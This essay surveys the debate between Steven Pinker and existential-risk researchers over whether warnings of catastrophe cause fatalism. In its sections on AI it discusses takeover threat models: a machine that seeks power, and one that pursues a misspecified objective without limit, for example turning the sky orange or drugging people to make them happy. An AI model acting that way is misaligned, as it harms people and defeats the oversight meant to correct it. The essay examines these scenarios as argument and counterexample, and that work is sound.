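# Does talk of existential risk do harm? Steven Pinker's charge of fatalism and the replies to it

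## How the dispute began and what it is about

In early 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker published *Enlightenment Now*, a long defence of progress. In the chapter "Existential Threats", he considered the possibility that humanity might destroy itself and argued that repeated warnings about it do harm. He thought these warnings provoke disastrous overreactions, draw attention away from problems that are certainly real, and persuade the public that effort is pointless. Researchers who study such dangers objected, and over the next two years the two sides argued in essays, blog posts and one long recorded conversation.

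### Pinker and his book

Pinker is a Harvard professor who has researched vision, language and social relations. General readers know him for his books on language, the mind and the decline of violence. *Time* and *Foreign Policy* have both listed him among the hundred most influential public intellectuals, as Reason noted in *Steven Pinker Loves the Enlightenment*, and Bill Gates called *Enlightenment Now* his new favourite book of all time. His writing on existential risk was therefore going to reach far more people than the specialist literature had.

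Pinker argues mostly from data in the book, and most of its seventy-five graphs show human life getting better over decades or centuries. In an interview with the Harvard Gazette, *Wielding data against doom and gloom*, he said that extreme poverty has fallen from 90 per cent of the world's population to 10, literacy has risen from about 15 per cent to more than 85, and the average lifespan has gone from about 30 years to about 71. He credits these gains to reason, science and humanism, by which he means the view that human well-being is the ultimate good. He denies that this makes him an optimist in the ordinary sense. In *Enlightenment Wars* (2019), he wrote that progress results from solving problems, and that how the future turns out "depends entirely on what we do now".

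However long a record of past gains is, a single event could end it. Pinker opens "Existential Threats" with this objection, using the image of a man who has fallen off a roof and reports at each floor that all is well so far. More evidence of past gains wouldn't answer the objection, so he goes through the dangers one by one. He regards some as figments, including the destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence. He regards climate change and nuclear war as real and far from solved, but solvable.

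Besides this sorting, Pinker considers what happens to people who constantly hear that the end is near. This matters to the whole book, which is meant to encourage effort. Someone who believes that the world gets worse whatever anyone does will sensibly stop trying and enjoy life while it lasts. Pinker told the Harvard Gazette that this is "the kind of fatalism I am pushing against". He finds it well beyond the literature on AI, and in *Enlightenment Wars* he complains of the "relentless fatalism" of environmental journalism and activism.

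### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The term covers an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, but not a pandemic that kills millions and leaves societies to recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined it in 2002, and a small field of research has grown up around it. Pinker's complaint is partly about the field's subject and partly about apocalyptic framing, which presents a danger as a coming end of the world rather than as a problem people can work on.

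Fatalism is the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. A smoker who thinks he will or won't get cancer whatever he does, and keeps smoking, is a fatalist about cancer, even if he isn't afraid of it. Fatalism also differs from pessimism, since a doctor may expect a patient to die and still operate.

Its opposite here is efficacy, the belief that a remedy works and that one can carry it out, alone or with others. The smoker has it if he thinks both that quitting would lower his risk and that he is able to quit. Unlike quitting smoking, dismantling a nuclear arsenal can't be done alone, so efficacy about global dangers depends largely on believing that one can act with others.

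The economist Paul Romer uses the term "conditional optimism" for the view that things can go well if people act, as opposed to the expectation that they will go well anyway. Both Pinker and his most persistent critic cite the idea with approval.

Neglectedness measures how little people already spend on a problem, and researchers use it as a guide to how much an extra unit of effort would achieve. The tenth scientist to study a rare disease will probably add more than the ten-thousandth to study a common one, other things being equal. Neglectedness is only a guide because other things are often not equal. The rare disease may be incurable or harmless, for example.

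### From the book to the conversation with Russell

Häggström (2019), in *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk*, traces the dispute to 2011, when Pinker wrote that the world no longer had to worry about a nuclear war that would end civilisation. In 2014 Pinker dismissed stories of AI catastrophe as a projection of alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who had admired Pinker's earlier books, debated him on a panel in Brussels in October 2017 and came away shocked. His account is partisan, but it does show that Pinker had been playing down such risks for years before the 2018 chapter.

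After the book came out, the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail* ran an essay that Pinker had adapted from it. In the essay, he summarizes the case against apocalyptic talk and ends by saying that the one measure certain not to make the world safer is "moaning that we're doomed".

Later in 2018 Phil Torres, a scholar of existential risk who now writes as Émile P. Torres, answered with *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres went through a few pages of the chapter almost sentence by sentence, checking the footnotes. Even sympathetic readers found this tiring. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do the most good, one commenter in the thread *Critique of Existential Threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* called the chapter "an extremely bad interlude in an otherwise excellent book" but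 wished for a shorter and more temperate reply. Another commenter thought Pinker was mostly on their side. Many of his critics accepted his account of progress and disagreed with him only about existential risk.

The dispute was most active in January 2019. Pinker published *Enlightenment Wars* to mark the paperback edition, answering his reviewers in general and calling the idea that artificial intelligence will displace humans a science-fiction fantasy. On 26 January, Torres presented the main findings of the longer critique in the magazine *Salon*, in *Steven Pinker's fake enlightenment* (2019). Pinker sent a reply to the biologist Jerry Coyne, who published it three days later on his website Why Evolution Is True as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019). Torres invited readers to look for further errors, "perhaps intentionally concealed", and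 Pinker suggested that Torres was defending a career.

Much of this dispute concerned who had said what and whether Pinker had quoted them fairly. One of the disputed quotations also bears on whether warnings do harm. To illustrate the danger of fatalism, Pinker had used a line from *The New York Times* saying that the grim facts should lead any reasonable person to conclude "that humanity is screwed". Torres traced the line to Kai Bird's review of a book about nuclear weapons and wrote to Bird, who replied that he had not meant that Armageddon was inevitable. Pinker answered, in the letter printed by Why Evolution Is True, that he had never attributed such a view to Bird and had used the words only to introduce his topic, "fatalism and its dangers". That is a fair defence of the quotation, but if Bird was no fatalist, his sentence is no evidence that people who warn are fatalists, and Pinker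 has to rest his case on what readers conclude from such sentences.

In the last and most useful exchange, Pinker and Stuart Russell discussed their disagreement directly. The Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk organisation that Pinker had named in his chapter, released the conversation on 15 June 2020 as *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, is co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence. Pinker had listed him in the book among the experts who doubt that advanced AI threatens humanity, but Russell had told Torres that this was incorrect.

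### Whether a danger is real, and what talk of it does

Two questions run together through the whole affair:

1. Is the danger real, and how large is it?
2. Does talking about it, in a given way and to a given audience, do good or harm?

Whether the risks are real and whether warning people about them does harm are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse. Pinker describes the gloom that warnings spread, then concedes that "people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real" and turns to whether they are. Torres objects that emotions are irrelevant only to whether a warning is true. They strongly affect whether people act on it, which matters most when the danger is real and somebody has to act. Torres is right about this, but evidence that warnings cause despair would not make the danger any smaller, nor would proof of the danger show that warnings help.

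Nuclear power illustrates how a true warning might do harm. Reactors can melt down, as the one at Chernobyl did in 1986. But in a conversation published by the Future of Life Institute, Pinker argued that the fear that followed was itself the catastrophe. He said it kept other countries from building reactors on the scale that France did, so they went on burning fossil fuels, which by his account kill more people every day than the accident killed in all. If he is correct, people heeded a warning about a real hazard and ended up worse off. Russell had already brought up Chernobyl to argue that the industry lost public support because it had paid too little attention to the risk beforehand. The two readings are compatible, since engineers may have neglected the risk before the accident and the public may have overreacted to it afterward.

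The best candidate in this literature for a false alarm that did good is one of Pinker's own examples, the millennium bug. A false alarm here is a warning that people act on although the danger is absent or much smaller than claimed. In the 1990s programmers feared that computers which stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000, and the world spent about a hundred billion dollars on repairs. Pinker holds that the threat was almost entirely imaginary. Torres disputes that, and also cites a conclusion by Retro Report, which makes short documentaries about old news stories, that the financial markets reopened quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 thanks to lessons from the repair work. This evidence is second-hand and hardly shows that the money was well spent, but a warning that is wrong about its danger can still have useful effects.

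The 2020 conversation shows that two people can give similar odds of catastrophe and still disagree about whether to discuss it. Asked for a forecast, Russell said that he did not find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would destroy humanity. This put him closer to Pinker than their reputations suggested. But Russell's confidence rested on his expectation that there would be early signs of trouble and that people would respond by making the systems safe or restricting them. He argued that nobody can correct a way of failing that nobody is willing to discuss, so in his view talking about the risk helps keep it low. Pinker accepted that engineers should look for failures in advance, but denied that speculation about the end of the species was part of that work.

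### The charges and the replies

Pinker brings three charges against apocalyptic talk, and each has met its own reply.

Pinker calls fatalism "the greatest danger of all". He argues that people who hear often enough that humanity is finished will believe it, and will see no reason to give anything up for a future they do not expect. His critics draw on long-standing research in risk communication on fear appeals, which are messages that try to change behaviour by describing a threat. They argue that fear alone does little to determine how people respond. The response depends more on whether the message also gives people a sense of efficacy, the belief that they can do something about the threat, so a warning with a credible remedy should move them to act.

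Critics argue that talk of existential risk diverts limited attention, money and talent. Gifted people who work on exotic dangers have less time for climate change or nuclear war, and a long list of possible catastrophes may make the few certain ones seem less urgent. Defenders reply that the less familiar dangers are so neglected that moving a handful more people to them would take almost nothing from the established causes and may achieve a great deal.

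Pinker also argues that false alarms can do harm. His examples include the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which its advocates justified on the grounds that Saddam Hussein might be building a nuclear weapon. Existential-risk researchers reply that failing to act in time on a real danger can be worse than taking any number of needless precautions, and that if the danger is extinction, nobody is left to learn from the mistake.

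These charges concern different people. The charge of fatalism is mainly about what the public comes to believe, the charge of diversion is about how researchers and donors use their time and money, and the charge of false alarms is about how governments use their power. A warning might therefore be harmless in a technical journal but harmful in a classroom or a cabinet meeting. The charges also depend to different degrees on whether the danger is real. Even an accurate warning could make people fatalistic, but AI is a diversion only if it deserves less attention than it gets, and nobody can call an alarm false without some view of the danger.

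## Pinker's case against apocalyptic talk

Pinker (2018) argues in *Enlightenment now* that apocalyptic thinking "has serious downsides". He is answering an objection he raises himself, that more thought about the dangers would seem to be better if human survival is at stake, and that a mistaken warning could at worst make people take unnecessary precautions. He names three downsides and repeats them in his essay for *The Globe and Mail*.

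### The three charges

He begins with false alarms, which he says can be catastrophes in their own right. The reasoning runs like this:

1. A government that believes its country faces destruction will do things it would otherwise think too dangerous.
2. Some of these things, such as starting a war or building more nuclear weapons, can kill a great many people or make a larger war more likely.
3. Some warnings of destruction are false.
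4. A false warning can therefore cost far more than a few needless precautions.

Pinker's historical examples of harmful false alarms are the invasion of Iraq and the "missile gap", a mythical Soviet lead in missiles that he blames for the arms race of the 1960s. He also thinks it is common sense for nuclear powers to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. He says the great powers refuse partly because they want to be free to use these weapons against other supposed existential threats, such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. If he is right, fear of doubtful dangers is helping to prolong a real one, although he names no government that has given this reason. His examples show only that false alarms can do harm. To show that warnings do more harm than good overall, he would also have to count the true ones.

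His second charge is that humanity has a "finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that exotic dangers use it up:

1. People have only so much money, talent and worry to spend on dangers.
2. Climate change and nuclear war are certainly real, and dealing with them will take immense effort.
3. Scenarios with tiny or unknown probabilities draw on the same budget.
4. People who hear about both together are bad at telling which deserves more concern.
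5. Adding the exotic scenarios to the list therefore leaves less effort and less urgency for the real dangers.

The first premise is plainly true of money and working hours. It is less obvious for anxiety, because Pinker also believes that a longer list of dangers makes people more afraid in total, which would mean that the amount of fear isn't fixed. The two ideas are compatible, since a person could be more frightened overall yet less concerned about nuclear war in particular. But someone would have to measure whether people respond this way.

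The longer list also leads to the charge that Pinker considers the most serious. As people add up the ways in which things could go badly, they come to think that something surely will:

1. People who hear again and again that the end is near come to believe that humanity is doomed.
2. Anyone who believes this has no reason to give up the convenience of fossil fuels, or to press governments to change their nuclear policies.
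3. The real dangers will not shrink unless many people do such things.
4. Constant talk of doom therefore makes the real dangers worse.

Pinker expects "reasonable people" to give up if they believe nothing can save humanity. Giving up would be a sensible response to that belief rather than panic, so the mistake is in the belief and not in what people do about it.

However, Pinker has to show that warnings make people fatalistic, not just gloomy or afraid. Someone who thinks civilisation has an even chance of collapsing this century, and that effort could improve the odds, has more reason to act than someone who thinks the chance is one in a million. Only someone who regards the outcome as settled has no reason to act. Pinker cites a 2013 survey in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that they should look after themselves and their loved ones.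 He also cites the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who thinks "collapse anxiety" is a major reason why Americans are not happier as their lives improve. This anxiety includes the belief that nobody can do anything about the collapse, so it is close to fatalism, but the harm Easterbrook describes is unhappiness, not inaction.

### Why he thinks people overestimate the danger

Pinker explains how a false belief in doom could become common through what psychologists call the availability bias. People are poor at judging probabilities, especially small ones, so they treat a scenario as likely if they can easily imagine it. Someone who can picture a robot uprising as clearly as a nuclear war may worry about both equally, and Pinker notes that Hollywood has made more than 250 films about the end of the world.

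The availability bias also explains how a long list of dangers can make people overestimate the total risk. The total should rise as dangers are added. If ten separate dangers each have a one in ten thousand chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about one in a thousand. But if each feels like a one in a hundred chance because it makes a vivid story, the total comes to nearly one in ten. Pinker's complaint has to be about the inflated estimate for each danger, since adding them up is correct.

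Detail misleads people in a similar way, because each added detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. In The Free Press' *Why Smart People Believe Stupid Things* (2024), a podcast interview, Pinker explains this with an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They described a politically active woman called Linda and asked how likely it was that she was a bank teller, and how likely that she was a feminist bank teller. People tend to think the second more likely, which is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

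He was talking about conspiracy theories there, but he makes the same complaint about AI. In Quillette's *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023), he accuses people who fear an AI catastrophe of not multiplying out the improbabilities. If a story has five steps, and each has a 50 per cent chance once the previous one has happened, the whole story has a chance of only about 3 per cent. This is a good reason to doubt any one detailed story, but a weaker reason to doubt that disaster could come by some route, because the chances of the different routes add up.

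Pinker also argues that news coverage makes the world look worse. He told McCabe (2018), in *It's not as bad as you think*, that wars make the news while the long fall in battle deaths does not, and that reporters seldom go back to a crisis after people have dealt with it. His example is homelessness in the United States, which the press covered heavily in the 1980s. The rate has since fallen a great deal, he said, but few people know it. Marchese (2021), in *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, asked him whether a pandemic, a climate crisis and rising authoritarianism were signs that the world was going to hell. Pinker answered that random events come in clusters, so we should expect several crises at once now and then, even if nothing connects them.

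Finally, Pinker thinks commentators who want to be taken seriously have a reason to be gloomy, because predicting disaster makes them seem serious and responsible, while giving a measured view makes them seem complacent and naive. Predicting the end can also be satisfying. He quotes the writer Eric Zencey, who observed that people who think they live in the last days can see their own lives as historically important. And such predictions fit an old kind of story, in which people reach for too much power and suffer for it, as Icarus, Faust and Frankenstein do.

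All this explains how a mistaken belief in doom could spread and last. It can't show that a particular belief is mistaken, because a true warning may also be vivid, frightening and good for the reputation of whoever gives it. Pinker needs a separate argument about the dangers themselves, and he begins it by questioning the experts' numbers.

### What the numbers report

When an expert gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.01 or 0.0001, Pinker writes, the figure is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". An insurer can work out how likely a house is to burn down by counting houses and fires, but nobody can run history thousands of times and count how often humanity dies out. Because the expert's figure is subjective, all the biases above can inflate it.

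He extends this to estimates that look more objective. Researchers who plot past wars by size find many small ones and a few enormous ones, in a pattern called a power law. Very large wars are rare in this pattern, but much less rare than they would be if war deaths varied the way people's heights do. Extending the curve gives an estimate of the chance of a war larger than any so far. Small differences in how one draws the curve can change that estimate a great deal, because there are few data points for the largest wars and they tend to stray from the curve. Pinker concludes that we know only that very bad things can happen.

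This argument counts against low estimates of existential risk as much as high ones. Pinker describes the exotic scenarios as having "minuscule or unknown probabilities", but if a probability is unknown, nobody knows that it is minuscule. He does accept probabilities for some events that happen only once. In the interview with The Free Press, he relied on prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, for the odds that Donald Trump would win the 2024 election. He could defend treating the two cases differently, because the markets' predictions can be checked against many elections, and there is no such record for human extinction. That is a fair reason to distrust any confident forecast about extinction, including a forecast that it won't happen.

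### What he does not claim

Pinker writes that nobody can promise that a cataclysm will never happen, and that the needless panic over the millennium bug does not make every warning a false alarm. He also does not expect our species to last for ever. A typical mammal species survives for about a million years, and an asteroid or a supervolcano could have killed off our ancestors at any time. He sees technology as the best protection against such events, since astronomers can track asteroids and engineers could push one off course.

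Pinker also denies that he is asking for complacency. He wants people to rank the threats, find out how to reduce them, and then do it. He puts climate change and nuclear war at the top. For the climate, he mentions carbon pricing, carbon-free energy, and carbon capture. For nuclear weapons, he recommends stronger international institutions, taking missiles off high alert, more stable deterrence, and cuts that each side can verify, until no weapons are left. He expects all this to take "enormous amounts of persuasion, pressure, and will".

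To show that progress is possible, Pinker says that the world has already cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent and its carbon dioxide emissions per dollar of economic output by 44 per cent. The second figure is less encouraging than it looks, because the climate responds to total emissions, which can keep rising if the economy grows fast enough. But both figures serve his purpose of giving people evidence that effort has worked before. He told Marchese that this is what "dislodges us from fatalism". For example, extreme poverty has fallen so far that trying to end it no longer seems utopian.

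Pinker accepts some alarming messages. When Marchese asked him whether any irrational beliefs were useful, he gave the example of news reports that blame a particular fire or storm on climate change. He considers the reasoning dubious, because a single event is weather and not climate. But people respond to images more than to trends, and if a dramatic image helps them appreciate a real trend, he has "no problem with using it that way". He therefore accepts that the availability bias can do some good when the danger is real. He objects to vivid stories about dangers he thinks are imaginary, and to stories that leave people thinking nothing can be done.

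### AI among the imaginary dangers

Pinker's case depends heavily on how he sorts the dangers. He considers overpopulation and the exhaustion of natural resources less fanciful than some, but on their way to being solved. He compares the threat from AI to the millennium bug, and gives a reason for dismissing each of the two ways people imagine AI destroying us.

In one kind of story, the machine wants power. Pinker replies that this confuses intelligence with dominance. Humans have both because natural selection produced them through competition, but a machine designed by people need not want to rule anyone. In the other kind, the machine destroys humanity by accident while single-mindedly pursuing a goal people gave it. Pinker finds this absurd because it assumes designers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing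 it, and a machine clever enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand what people had asked for.

Pinker does not say that discussing nuclear war reduces concern about the climate, even though nuclear war has never destroyed civilisation, nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, and films about it are as frightening as films about robots. He wants people to discuss it more usefully. If he were wrong about AI, and it were about as dangerous as nuclear war, he would have to treat it the same way. The researchers he accuses of wasting their talent would then be doing what he recommends, identifying a threat and looking for ways to reduce it. The charge of fatalism would still apply, but researchers could answer it by changing how they talk about AI, without giving up the subject.

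### How he has restated the charge

Pinker has repeated the argument many times since the book came out, and its emphasis has changed. Soon after publication, he told McCabe that there was a risk of radicalism as well as fatalism. People who think their institutions are beyond repair may want to destroy them in the hope that whatever replaces them will be better, and demagogues do well among such people. This is plausible, but it complicates his original claim. If gloom makes some people give up and others join a revolution, it doesn't reliably make people passive, and he doesn't explain what determines how someone will respond.

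In the 2020 conversation with Stuart Russell that the Future of Life Institute published, Pinker emphasised the second charge most. He said that the research centres and clever people who worry about AI as an existential risk were "misallocating our worry budget", and he added pandemics to the real dangers that deserve their attention. He rejected the argument that extinction would be so great a loss that even a tiny chance of it justifies a large effort. He also said that fear can make people abandon useful technologies, a harm he had left out of the essay's three charges. His examples were nuclear power and genetically modified crops. He thought the crops could improve nutrition and save water and pesticides, but that worst-case fears had led governments to ban or overregulate them. He thought the word "existential" did not help ordinary discussions of safety. But he conceded that perhaps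 he had "overestimated the common sense of the AI community", and its members did need a warning against building a machine that pursues its goals without limit.

By 2023, when chatbots had made AI a common topic, Pinker was mostly attacking the reasoning behind the fear. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* introduced an email exchange between the two on the subject. In a passage from it that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker describes people who begin with a couple of assumptions and add one doubtful step after another until they are far from anything plausible. He thinks they do this because their community prides itself on brainpower. This is the Linda argument again, and it concerns whether the danger is real, not whether talking about it causes despair.

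In 2024 Pinker repeated the psychological charge, this time against the news media. He told The Free Press that "doom mongering" in the mainstream press casts a pall over the future, and that he thinks it damages the mental health of large numbers of people. As evidence, he cited readers who write to him that his data make it easier to get out of bed in the morning or to motivate their students. These readers liked the book enough to write, so their letters are weak evidence about the public in general. In the same interview, speaking of threats to American democracy, he said that worrying about foreseeable risks makes them less likely and that people ought to do it. Fatalism remained one of his themes in ABC's podcast episode *Steven Pinker thinks we're worried about the wrong things* (January 2026), where he discussed climate anxiety and how to find a balance between fatalism and naive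 optimism.

His most important restatement came in September 2026. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 20 per cent, had challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined and wrote an open letter in *Quillette* instead. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, in which the Chinese technology site IT之家 relayed the letter's main points from a report by the news site The Decoder, Pinker still thinks that people exaggerate the risk of extinction. But he admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not foresee how recklessly companies would release them. He now takes seriously the risks of bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents that act without adequate constraints. He argues that careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control, helps with these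 risks, and that playing up doomsday does not.

Pinker's admission about recklessness matters most for his argument. In 2018 he dismissed the story of accidental destruction partly because nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful machine control without testing it. Releasing products carelessly is much less reckless than giving AI control of the planet, but it makes the designers' good sense harder to rely on. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander also argues that Pinker has doubted since 2019 that AI would become much more intelligent, and that each new generation of models has proved him wrong. Alexander is an opponent and says he is angry, but Pinker has now conceded part of his point about the capability of language models. The two mistakes show that Pinker's sense of what is far-fetched has been unreliable on this subject, though neither shows that AI will destroy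 humanity. He had used that sense to decide which warnings were a waste of worry.

Pinker also makes a weaker claim about doomsday talk in the letter than in his 2018 book. In the book he said such talk could endanger humanity, and in the letter he says it does not help. If some dangers from AI are real, people who work on AI safety are no longer wasting their talent by his own standard. Like Pinker, Alexander wants better safety research, but he also wants an international agreement to slow AI down. The charge of diversion now applies mainly to the time people spend on extinction scenarios.

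## How existential-risk researchers replied

Most of the people Pinker had criticised denied that they were preaching doom. Torres made this reply at length in 2018, and others made shorter and friendlier versions of it the same year. In 2020, Russell argued instead that the careful engineering Pinker relies on begins with somebody describing how a machine could go wrong, however alarming the description is.

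### Whether the field preaches doom

Pinker complained that few writers on technological risk think about what "the drumbeat of doom" does to people. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres names several who have. The earliest is Bostrom, who wrote in one of the field's founding papers that the point was not to wallow in gloom but to "take a sober look at what could go wrong", so that people could find ways to improve their chances of survival.

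Torres also mentions the Oxford researchers Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord and the physicist Max Tegmark, who have all stressed "existential hope", the counterpart of existential risk, which draws attention to how good the future could be if people manage the dangers well. For example, someone warning about engineered viruses would also describe how the same biology could end infectious disease. In the conversation that the Future of Life Institute published, the host first asked Pinker and Russell about the benefits of AI, said their answers held a lot of existential hope, and only then asked about extinction.

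Torres's own introductory book on existential risk raises the same concern about fatalism as Pinker. It warns readers about what Jennifer Jacquet calls the "anthropocebo effect", a pessimism that leads people to accept human destruction as inevitable and so makes the damage worse.

Pinker said only that few writers think about this problem, so a handful of examples doesn't quite refute him, but it does show that leading people in a small field had noticed it. However, the examples are evidence of what the writers intended, and Pinker's charge is about what the public takes away. One example slightly supports him. Bostrom suspected that scholars had neglected the subject partly because it is so depressing. If he was right, gloom was keeping capable people from working on the dangers, although someone can avoid a depressing subject without believing that the outcome is settled.

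Martin Rees, the astrophysicist whom Pinker credits with tapping "a rich vein of catastrophism", thought the odds that our present civilisation would survive the century were no better than even. Torres calls this perhaps the most radical estimate from any respectable scholar, but reads it as a conditional claim about what may happen unless humanity changes course. Torres compares Rees to a doctor who tells a patient that he has a 50 per cent chance of dying unless he changes his habits. A fatalistic doctor would say that the patient was going to die whatever he did. The comparison is a good one, and it clears Rees of fatalism. But "even odds" fits in a headline more easily than the condition attached to it, and someone who sees only the headline may not know whether Rees thinks the outcome can be changed.

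### Quotations, authorities and biases

Torres accused Pinker of taking two quotations completely out of context: Kai Bird's line about humanity being "screwed" and Eric Zencey's remark about the appeal of living in the last days. Torres found that Pinker had taken Zencey's remark from a magazine article that gave no source for it, and had called Zencey an engineer when he was a political economist. Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but that people kept using it to make him look like a sceptic about ecological collapse, which he was not.

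The remark comes from a 1988 essay in which Zencey described his earlier hopes. He had expected environmental ruin to bring down industrial society and make way for a freer, less centralised one, and he recalled that he and others like him were "optimists, filled with confidence in the power of education". His memoir shows that someone can expect a kind of apocalypse without being a fatalist, though it can't show how common this is.

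Pinker replied in January 2019 that the disputed quotations were apt sayings he could just as easily have paraphrased. Zencey had confirmed to him that he did warn about the seductiveness of apocalyptic thinking, but added that being seductive did not make such thinking wrong. Pinker has the stronger argument here, because a writer may quote someone for an observation that person still stands by, even if they disagree about nearly everything else. But Zencey's observation is about why people enjoy predicting the end, so it isn't evidence of how their predictions affect anyone else.

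In the same reply, Pinker complained that Torres had offered no defence against his arguments, only the authority of people Torres agreed with. Torres does rely heavily on authority in places. In the longer critique, Torres cites an informal survey by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent, and says it would be anti-intellectual to ignore such experts. Pinker's doubts about subjective numbers apply fully to this figure. People who already think extinction likely are also more inclined to study it, so a survey of specialists may partly reflect who chose the subject. But Pinker also appeals to authority when he says in his reply that most AI researchers dismiss the threat and refers readers to the list in his book, which wrongly included Russell.

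The complaint also leaves out what Torres says about psychological biases. Pinker had listed biases that make people overestimate the danger, and Torres lists others that make them underestimate it. One is the observation selection effect. Suppose that a certain kind of asteroid strike has killed everyone on half of all inhabited planets. Only the other half still have astronomers, who will find no such strike in their planets' histories and may conclude that these strikes are very rare. For the same reason, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that it is safe.

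This makes a long record of survival weaker evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence that the danger is great. It also doesn't affect most of Pinker's graphs, because famines and wars leave many survivors who can record the deaths.

Torres also mentions the disjunction fallacy, in which people judge one event to be more likely than the chance that at least one of several events, including that one, will happen. Pinker had argued that a longer list of dangers makes people overestimate the total risk, whereas this fallacy would make them underestimate it. People make both mistakes, but neither Pinker nor Torres had evidence about which is stronger when someone reads a list of ways the world could end.

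Another reply took up Pinker's doubts about the numbers themselves. *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow*, a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a paper that Ord wrote in 2010 with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. The post draws on it to argue that uncertainty about an estimate of risk is a reason for more concern, not for setting the risk aside. A made-up example shows why:

1. A safety study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion.
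2. One such study in a thousand contains a serious mistake.
3. When the study is mistaken, the true chance of disaster is one in a thousand.
4. The overall chance is therefore about one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the study is wrong.

The overall risk is a thousand times higher than the study says, even though the study is almost certainly right. This is a problem for Pinker's claim that the chance of an exotic disaster is "minuscule", because a possible mistake changes the smallest estimates most. But the argument gives no figure to use instead. Someone who thinks the disaster would be almost impossible even if the study were wrong will still get a tiny number.

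### Russell's argument from engineering

Pinker trusts engineers to make AI safe as a matter of course. In the 2020 conversation, he quoted a remark of Russell's own, that nobody talks about building bridges that don't fall down, because people just call it building bridges. In the same way, Pinker said, AI that avoids idiotic disasters is just AI. Russell agreed that this should be the standard, but disagreed about how engineers reach it. His argument runs like this:

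1. Engineers make a complex machine safe by finding the ways it could fail and changing the design.
2. They can't design against a failure that nobody has described.
3. A very powerful machine could fail on a very large scale, so an honest description of its failures will sometimes be frightening.
4. If people treat such descriptions as irresponsible, engineers will not look for those failures or prevent them.
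5. Pinker's confidence that AI will be safe therefore depends on people being free to have the discussions he objects to.

Russell gave the example of a nuclear reactor cooled by molten sodium. If the sodium came into contact with the water on the turbine side, the resulting explosion could rip open the containment. It is an engineer's job to describe this possibility, however horrible, and nobody would accuse the engineer of being against electricity for doing so.

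Russell thinks AI has a failure of this kind. In what he calls the standard model, people give a system an objective and the system finds the best way to achieve it, but people always leave something out. A list of what human beings value might include health and schools, but it probably won't mention the colour of the sky, because nobody is proposing to change it. Yet many people would be very upset if someone turned the sky orange with pink stripes. A powerful system can change anything its objective leaves out, and will often push such things to extremes if that helps even slightly to achieve the objective. Pinker had objected that real machines have many goals, not one. Russell replied that this makes no difference, because a list of a thousand goals can still leave out a million things.

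Russell told the Future of Life Institute that trying to solve the problem without mentioning it was "more like the culture of the communist party committee in Chernobyl", which went on insisting that nothing bad was happening. The comparison is a little unfair, since those officials were denying an accident that had already happened and Pinker was doubting one that might never happen. But Russell's point does not depend on the comparison, because the sodium engineer is also talking about an accident that has not happened yet.

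Pinker answered that he favoured anticipating failures and testing for them. He objected to particular stories, such as a machine that floods a town to control the water level or one that cures cancer by using everyone as guinea pigs. He thought these were too far from anything engineers would build to count as reasonable failure modes, particularly when people called them "existential". He called them "speculations on how the human species might end" rather than ordinary engineering discussions. In 2019 he had described Russell's method as imagining an outlandish technology without safeguards and then announcing that it needs them.

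Russell replied that the outlandish stories are meant to show why easy solutions fail. When someone proposes telling the machine to make everyone happy, for example, someone else points out that it could do so by putting everyone on a drip of antidepressants. Philosophers argue this way all the time, and Russell noted that nobody calls G. E. Moore naive for using the same kind of objection against the theory that pleasure is the only good.

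Much of the disagreement arises because Russell uses the stories as counterexamples, which only have to be possible, while Pinker judges them as forecasts, which have to be likely. They are poor forecasts. A newspaper reader who sees one without the surrounding argument will probably take it as a forecast, as Pinker does.

Pinker also said that engineers would "test the living daylights" out of any system before giving it control over anything. Russell was much less confident in testing. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a flaw in its arithmetic circuits, and a full test of a powerful AI would have to simulate the world in which it acts. He also doubted that developers would reliably avoid foolish objectives. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, once told him that only someone extremely stupid would put a wrong objective into a powerful system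 and use it across the world. When Russell asked about maximising clicks, LeCun said that Facebook had stopped doing that years ago because it was the wrong objective. A social network that maximises clicks is far from a threat to the species, but it is an example of the mistake that Pinker thought no competent designer would make.

Russell wins this argument as far as engineers are concerned, since Pinker's concession that AI developers may need the warning after all grants most of what Russell was asking for. Pinker's remaining objection concerns everyone else. Torres had already asked in 2018 whether Pinker was worried about specialists or the general public, and Pinker's chapter doesn't distinguish them. A designer has to know how a machine could fail, and the public needs to know because, as Torres also points out, voters choose the politicians who decide what to do about it. This only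 helps if frightened voters ask for something useful, and the sodium example doesn't show whether they will.

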